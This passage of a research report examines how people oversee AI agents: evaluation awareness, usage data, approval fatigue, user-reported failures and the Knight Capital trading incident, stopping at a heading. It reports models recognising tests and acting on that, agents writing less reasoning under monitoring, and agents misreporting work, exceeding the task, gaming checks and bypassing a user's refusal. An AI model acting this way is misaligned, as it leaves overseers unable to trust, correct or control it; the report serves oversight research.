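All these experiments assume that an agent behaves in a test roughly as it would at work. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor is watching.

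A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on its conclusion. Anthropic looked for cases where the model did act on it by examining its internal activity as well as its text. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's result that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or by how much.

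An agent's belief that a task is a test could distort the results in either direction. The agent might be more careful than usual, which would make the measured rate of overreach too low. It might also be more reckless because it treats the victims as imaginary, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible because a model could make the same mistake in real work.

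Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, and models are harder to compare if some recognise tests more often than others. Kanchi therefore reports results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 separately. Neither model ever interfered with the other agent's work, but Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising the test, so its restraint is weaker evidence of how it would behave on a company's real systems.

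## Usage data on how much freedom operators give agents

Records of real use avoid part of this problem because the tasks, files and users are real. Most of these records belong to the companies that sell agents. These companies can often see how long an agent ran, whether the user had turned off approval prompts and when the user stopped the agent. They usually can't see whether anyone was watching while the agent ran, or whether it stayed within its mandate.

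### Two sources with different blind spots

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is one of the most detailed accounts. It uses data from Claude Code and from the public API, through which thousands of other companies connect their own products to Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and see each approval and interruption, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software work. The API covers a much wider range of work, but there Anthropic can't tell which requests belong to the same session, so it sampled 998,481 separate tool calls. If an agent leaked a customer list in forty harmless-looking steps, the sample might include only one of them and so miss the leak.

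Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits 200 files is 200 times as likely to appear as one that sends a single email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

The data on timings, approval settings and interruptions come from Claude Code's records. Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations, so they had Claude label anything that required reading them, such as how complex a task was or why someone interrupted.

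### How long agents run

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since fallen somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users brought different work.

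Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it harder tasks. But turn length is a rough measure of freedom, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner, and a user may watch all of a 45-minute turn or leave the agent unattended.

Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure measures how long a person would need rather than how long the agent runs. A user who expects an agent to fail at half of such tasks also has a good reason to give it shorter ones.

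### From approving to interrupting

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

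Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. The advice may be sound, but it also suits Anthropic, whose product is more convenient with fewer approval prompts. The same two trends also have other explanations.

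First, the experienced users may be different kinds of people from the new users. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have approved everything automatically from their first week, while more cautious people may have used the product less or given it up. Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time to separate the effect of experience from differences in who keeps using the product.

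Default settings may also explain part of the rise, since the product started everyone on manual approval and people may simply have found the option to turn it off over time. Auto mode is now the default for most subscribers, so the 20% to 40% range applies to a setup that most new users no longer start with.

Nor is every interruption an act of supervision. According to Claude's labels, people interrupted for these reasons, among others:

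| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

In about a third of interruptions, the user is clearly correcting the agent. Some of the 17% may also be corrections, since "excessive" could include doing more than the user asked. But these shares are for all users together, so they don't show whether experienced users interrupt more because they notice more mistakes, have less patience, or attempt harder work that needs more of their input.

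Finally, users have more opportunities to interrupt a longer turn. In a later Anthropic study, a novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. That study rated expertise at the task, not experience with the product. But if turns also grew from 5 to 12 actions as users gained experience with the product, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% of turns but fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

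The rate at which people interrupt an agent is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this fall as a sign that the agent needed less help, but it takes more frequent interruptions by experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, a rise or fall in the rate is not enough to show that oversight is working.

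Researchers outside the company have found a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then objected, usually with a correction or a report that something didn't work. Objecting afterwards works well enough for unreleased code, but it would be little use if the agent had just emailed a customer.

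The combined evidence makes it unlikely that experienced users generally turn off approval and stop paying attention. It doesn't show that they supervise as well as they did when they approved each action, or that they catch more errors. Experiments can test both more directly.

### When the agent stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude's labels suggest that it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%). Only the stops for approval directly concern whether an action is within the mandate, though a vague request can also leave that unclear.

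Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. The two findings are compatible if questions and interruptions are both uncommon. Anthropic also warns that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

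This looks like a sensible division of labour, but the percentages count trivial and disastrous decisions equally. If a user tells an agent to clean up old branches and it deletes a colleague's work, the user made the plan, but the damage came from an execution decision. It can also be unclear who made a decision. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks the first, the user has made a planning decision, but from a list that Claude wrote.

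In Anthropic's data, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. *TraceLab* (2026), a separate collection of coding-agent records, recorded a similar figure, about 11 tool calls per request. Anthropic also found that Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

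The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A user can usually discard a bad edit before anyone else sees it, but a bad deployment may reach customers immediately.

The study covers only interactive sessions, where a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic describes the excluded non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity. That use would include an agent started by a timer at night with no user in the conversation, so the data probably omit many of the least supervised cases.

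### What 0.8% means at a million actions

Anthropic reports that about 80% of tool calls on its public API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% of these calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Agents make so many tool calls that these percentages still amount to large numbers. In a million calls, 0.8% is 8,000 irreversible actions, and at least 270,000 calls would have no apparent human involvement. If irreversible actions were as likely as others to involve a person, about 2,200 of the 8,000 would happen without one.

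The true overlap could be smaller, because operators may guard irreversible actions more carefully. It could also be larger, because people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where step-by-step approval is less practical. Individual operators also differ from the average. An agent that writes to customers all day will take irreversible actions far more often than one that edits code.

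All these figures come from Claude's labels, and small labelling errors could change a rate as low as 0.8% substantially. If Claude wrongly labelled 1% of all calls as reversible, the true rate would be 1.8%. If it instead wrongly labelled 0.8% of all calls as irreversible, the true rate would be zero. Claude also had to judge each call separately, but two actions that are reversible on their own can be irreversible together, as when an agent deletes a file and then its only backup.

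In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified something as having no human involvement, but it sometimes mistook other input for involvement, such as when the "user message" was only a text for the agent to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, though some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests rather than real attacks.

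The low rate of irreversible actions does help anyone deciding where to put approval prompts. If a clerk needs two minutes to check an action, checking a million would take more than 33,000 hours, while checking only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take about 267. Saving that time depends on recognising an irreversible action before the agent takes it, whereas Anthropic labelled the actions afterwards.

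### Shorter runs in company systems

Developers of company systems reported keeping them under tighter control. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that were in production or on trial with real users. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about human intervention, 68% (about 41) said their system ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said it ran for fewer than five.

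Ten steps is close to the average number of actions per prompt in Claude Code, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. But Claude Code can take many more steps if a task requires it, whereas many of these systems must follow a fixed path. In 20 additional case studies, 16 teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks, though it chooses how to do each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

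Other restrictions limit the damage an agent can do. At one company, an agent that investigates faults can read the company's systems and write a bug report, but an engineer has to make any changes.

These figures come from developers' descriptions, not logs. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, an online course and industry events, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all deployed agents. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so the ten-step figure is more than a year old and reflects models that developers have since replaced several times.

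### Longer tasks and several agents at once

More recent data from OpenAI show people handing over larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of Codex. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A model estimated the task lengths from a small sample of accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

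Outside OpenAI, about 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never had two agents working at once in the week before 11 June. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running together at some point. The heaviest 1% of staff users each accumulated about 71 hours of agent work a day. A person supervising for all 24 hours would have about 20 minutes for each hour of that work.

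OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to ordinary workplaces because they know the product unusually well and the company doesn't limit how much they use it. Johnston and colleagues present them as a preview of what others may do once the obstacles to using agents are small. That will depend partly on whether other organisations can check so much work.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

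OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents now complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The amount of freedom that suits an agent checking training runs would therefore be far too much for the same agent writing inference code.

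Open-source developers also let agents do more over the year. Baumann and colleagues classify a session as "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user finally saved to the project. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the latest months of data, which run to September. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted almost an hour. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a sub-agent.

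Users kept 65% of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean the code was better or that users checked it less. Less checking would be more worrying, because vibe-coded work introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The developers in this dataset are early adopters who chose to share their sessions, so others may work differently.

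### What developers disclose about control

Outsiders can see usage data only when a developer collects and publishes them, so for most products they have to rely on the documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers had made public by 31 December 2025 about 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which companies build their own agents. Some of these products will have changed since then.

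| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Shows detailed records of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| Documents no default practice for disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes no results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| Has no information on testing by third parties | 23 |

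Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. Only four agents had their own system cards, which are safety documents covering the agent as well as the model inside it. This is a serious gap because testing the model alone doesn't cover the agent's tools and permissions.

An empty entry doesn't prove a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues read documentation and tried demonstrations where they could, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. A documented stop button doesn't show how quickly the agent stops or what happens to actions already under way.

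Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. The browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. On some company platforms, operators could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so an operator who noticed one agent sending wrong invoices would also have to stop the agents that were working properly.

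## What users and developers report in interviews, surveys and forum posts

Users can describe what they expected an agent to do and why they stopped checking its work. Usage logs and product documentation can't show the first and seldom show the second. *Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026.

### From forum posts to 23 kinds of failure

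The researchers counted a post as a report of failure only if it described a problem with how an agent carried out a task, such as doing more than the user asked or falsely claiming to have finished. They excluded general complaints and posts about outages or about agents that couldn't solve a problem.

The researchers read posts until they had 120 that met this definition, 15 from each community, and sorted them into categories. A language model then searched larger and larger samples for failures that didn't fit these categories, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. Finally, a model went through every post and found 4,367 reports containing 6,623 separate failures.

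Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand to check the model. About 95% of the failures it flagged were genuine, but it missed about a third of the failures the researchers found. It had already flagged most of these posts, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | It keeps running and gets nowhere |
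| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports work it never did |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | It changes things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds surer than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing the job |

The most common single complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4%). One user's agent got stuck in a loop, apologising 64 times and trying to stop itself 294 times. The next most common complaints were that agents ignored explicit instructions (13.0%), departed from the expected plan (11.5%) and misreported their own actions (10.3%).

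Many of these failures happen within the agent's mandate. For example, an agent that loops all night may waste a lot of money. Agents worked outside the task in 7.5% of the failures and took consequential steps without asking in another 4.2%. Only 1.2% of the complaints were that an agent asked too often, though people may not bother to post about an unnecessary prompt.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of the total to 20.7%, while the share for stopping and resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers suggest that models got better at following instructions and that people then gave them longer tasks, which have more room for waste. That's plausible, but the shares add up to 100%, so one can fall just because people complain more about something else.

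These percentages describe what people posted, not how often agents fail. In about one in six or seven of the reported failures (15.4%), an agent ran on without making progress. Calculating how often agents do this would require a count of all the tasks people gave them, including the ones that went well, and nobody posts those in full. The 4,367 reports in 163,487 posts don't mean that agents fail 2.7% of the time either, because many posts aren't about a particular task. People also tend to write about failures that were serious or strange, and they can't write about the ones they never noticed.

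### What 73 users remembered

In July and August 2026, the same researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegate to agents. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them.

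With these reminders, at least one person reported experiencing each category of failure. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it from memory. Across the categories, the share of people who had experienced a failure was almost uncorrelated with how often people recalled it unprompted (−0.06) or with its rank on Reddit (0.03).

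People tended to expect more severe failures, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Some of these ratings came from people imagining a failure. Those who had experienced one generally rated it less severe and easier to notice, but they could only report failures they had noticed. One person in 14 had experienced an agent exposing information, so leaks may be rare or users may seldom find out about them. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the scenario figures are also rough, but they're a better guide to what users encounter than the forum counts.

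Severity ratings can also understate how much work a failure causes. One user discarded everything an agent had changed and redid the fix by hand, but rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was still somewhat likely to delegate again.

People who had experienced a failure tended to respond by rewriting their instructions or checking more, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. The experienced users may know what is practical, but an agent can still ignore a better-worded instruction, and agents ignoring instructions was the second most common complaint on Reddit.

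### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that supervision starts well before anything goes wrong and identified four kinds of oversight work.

Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits and write standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file that explained the project to the agent. Still, several felt they had little control over what the agent did, and one had to use an agent that another team had configured.

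Many developers plan the work with the agent. They ask for a draft plan, correct it, and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the core of the code to show the agent what they wanted. The hard part is knowing how much detail to give. One developer compared it to describing a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may build exactly that route, whereas a good programmer would see that the length of the break should be adjustable.

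Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. They glanced at its reasoning or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Their attempts to correct the agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Such an agent is only partly steerable, because its user can stop it but can't reliably redirect it.

Most of the effort went into reviewing finished work, typically by going through the changed files one by one. This is slow because the reviewer didn't write the code. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the program was put together. Each correction also means another review, since the agent may have changed something else.

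The developers coped by assuming that an agent had followed its plan, that code which passed its tests was correct, and that a quick look would reveal any problem. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent, and one felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. Still, experiments on supervisors have found errors that remained despite a sensible plan and a passed test, and two agents can share a misunderstanding.

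Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the tasks were small. That may explain why so few watched their agents live. A year later, the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of 203 developers watched an agent's output and intervened when needed.

### Approval that doesn't mean agreement

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

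A third of respondents (33.6%) also admitted that they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another found that approving each step defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee, who had three hours to deliver, read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

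Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. They describe a research proposal, Hedwig, that learns from developers' decisions and feedback when a coding agent should ask for input. Such a system could learn to stop asking because a tired user kept clicking "allow".

Approving quickly isn't always careless, though. Someone whose agent has asked to run the same harmless test forty times has good reason to stop reading the prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Users could be approving that many because they are exhausted or because agents mostly ask for reasonable things, and neither the figure nor the interviews can distinguish between these explanations.

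The interviews also illustrate the gap between permission and mandate. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Nobody could have detected the problem from a log of permitted actions, because only the user knew that the other projects were off limits. Another person refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued by another method. The user couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusal. A simple deny button doesn't distinguish between "don't open my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password".

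### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care over an agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 61% of them often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Actions such as reading a secret file or deleting data may leave no trace in the code the developer later inspects.

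The 61% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes everyone who often approved, with little scrutiny, at least one of the seven kinds of action Wu and colleagues asked about. The share for individual kinds ranged from 21% of all respondents for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Some of these approvals were probably sensible.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the gap.

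Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried about having to answer for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that these developers anticipate the blame.

About 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Reading code they hadn't written was the most demanding activity.

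### How well people judge their own supervision

Users can explain a deliberate choice not to check an AI's work, even if it looks like inattention to others. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their coding experiment, one user knew they weren't checking low-priority work and called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One realised this when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". Surveys will miss these unnoticed lapses whenever nothing goes visibly wrong.

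Answers about attention and understanding can also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. In the same survey, 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behave, whereas almost half of the people interviewed at length described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviewees may have known less, but it is also easier to tick "full understanding" in a survey than to explain to an interviewer how an agent decides when to ask for permission.

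People's sincere impressions of their own work can be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a study of early-2025 tools in which experienced developers believed AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with it.

Self-reports can still be of some use as a measure of oversight. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a hidden error, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden error and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. Comparing different people's ratings didn't work, because some people tend to give higher scores. A manager might therefore learn something by asking reviewers whether they had checked less than usual, provided they won't get into trouble for answering honestly.

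### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these lapses are part of a larger problem: "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors need to sustain their attention, understand what the agent is doing, and have enough skill to recognise a mistake. Long sessions of approving requests wear down their attention, and handing over the work removes the practice that maintains their skills. As agents improve, supervisors get less practice, while the failures that remain become rarer and more difficult.

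*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses people who monitor automatic industrial processes. If the system fails, the operator may have to take over, which requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can move the process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and automation takes away the practice operators need to take over successfully. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people also need time to switch from watching to controlling, and an agent working at machine speed may not give them that time.

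Mitchell and colleagues also suspect a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review less likely. This is a reasonable inference from how such training works, but they present it as a possibility and don't measure it in any deployed agent.

The evidence for skill loss is thinner than their slogan suggests, and much of it comes from other kinds of work:

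- **Aviation** has the best-established evidence. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves pilots' hand skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation and diagnose failures. Supervisors of agents depend on the same mental skills.
- **Medicine** has one contested field study. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, a kind of growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. The study was observational, so something else may have changed too.
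- **Programming** has a controlled study, which *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes. Developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who had done the same tasks without it. This shows that they learned less from the task, not that they lost a skill they already had.
- **Office work** has a survey of 319 people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that those with more confidence in AI did less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills kept it up. Confidence in AI may cause the drop, or people who dislike checking may be quicker to trust it.

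*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) likewise concludes that surveys taken at a single moment don't establish a decline in skill. None of these studies spent months following people who supervise agents to see whether they caught fewer errors. Some people say their own skills have declined, such as a student who told Dissanayake and colleagues "my coding skills are getting rusty", but someone can feel rusty and still catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on Dhanorkar's interview study, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same claim.

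A reviewer who is too tired to keep reading prompts may recover with a break or a change of task, but one who has lost the skill to do the work needs to practise it without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both remedies, along with planted errors to show when a reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes. They concede that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

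They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan.

### Overseeing goals instead of single actions

People don't have to supervise an agent's every action. They can set the goal and the limits beforehand, when they are rested, and judge the result afterwards. *Babysitting AI Agents* proposes interfaces that support this. A dry run would show how the agent had understood the task before it acted. While the agent worked, the display would group its actions by goal and flag changes to the terms of the delegation. Afterwards, the user could check screenshots or a replay instead of relying on the agent's own account.

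In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned stopping a risky command. When asked what would make them grant more autonomy, 59% of those whose answers could be classified wanted better limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of what they are doing, or ways to contain and undo mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since their remedies include fixed limits on autonomy and reviewing related changes in one batch.

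Overseeing goals and results would resolve most of the complaint about attention, because making five considered decisions a day is less tiring than answering a prompt every ten seconds. It works less well for actions that can't be undone, which still need a hard limit or prior approval because judging the result comes too late.

Developers still need skill when they delegate coding to agents. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues thought people could treat an agent's code as a "complete black box" if the tests captured everything the customer wanted. People would then have to take full responsibility for the tests, and writing a test for refunds requires knowing that refunds can go wrong. Programmers have mostly learned such things by making mistakes in code they wrote themselves, and they are now giving that work to agents.

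## Cases in which software acted faster than its operators could respond

Four incidents left enough of a record to work out what people had authorised, what the software did, when somebody noticed and how it stopped. Forum posts and interviews seldom include exact times, logs or the other side's account. The earliest of the four incidents happened a decade before anyone built agents on language models.

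### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong at the firm on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

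The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges until it had filled the original. No automatic control limited how much of the firm's money it could commit in total, so its permissions went far beyond what this task required.

Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers. The function used a counter to determine when an order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

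| Time on 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 | An internal system emails staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such messages before trading opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server begins filling customer orders and, without the counter, keeps going. |
| At the opening | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account but can't quickly tell where it comes from. |
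| While trading continues | Staff remove the new software from the seven servers that work. This switches on the old function there too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. |

In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. The trades left Knight with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in others it had sold. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

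Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any time, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and they tried to repair it while it was still trading. Their risk-monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second.

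Knight hadn't designed the 97 emails as alerts, and its staff didn't generally read them. The SEC thinks a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the whole event, but its order doesn't include the number of similar messages that arrived on an ordinary morning. A simpler control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it didn't send that information to the router.

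Knight bore most of the cost, and the losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the loss. This was its first penalty under a 2010 rule on brokers' risk controls, according to its press release (SEC, 2013).

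The order holds the firm responsible and doesn't name the technician, which is the opposite of what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. The order also criticises Knight for learning too little from an accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without checking what else could send bad orders.

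Wiener's problem arose because people had given a task, and the power to spend money on it, to software whose actions they couldn't follow. This happened even though no language model was involved and a router that follows fixed rules probably wouldn't count as an agent under Ferreira's tests.

### The inbox deletion, February 2026

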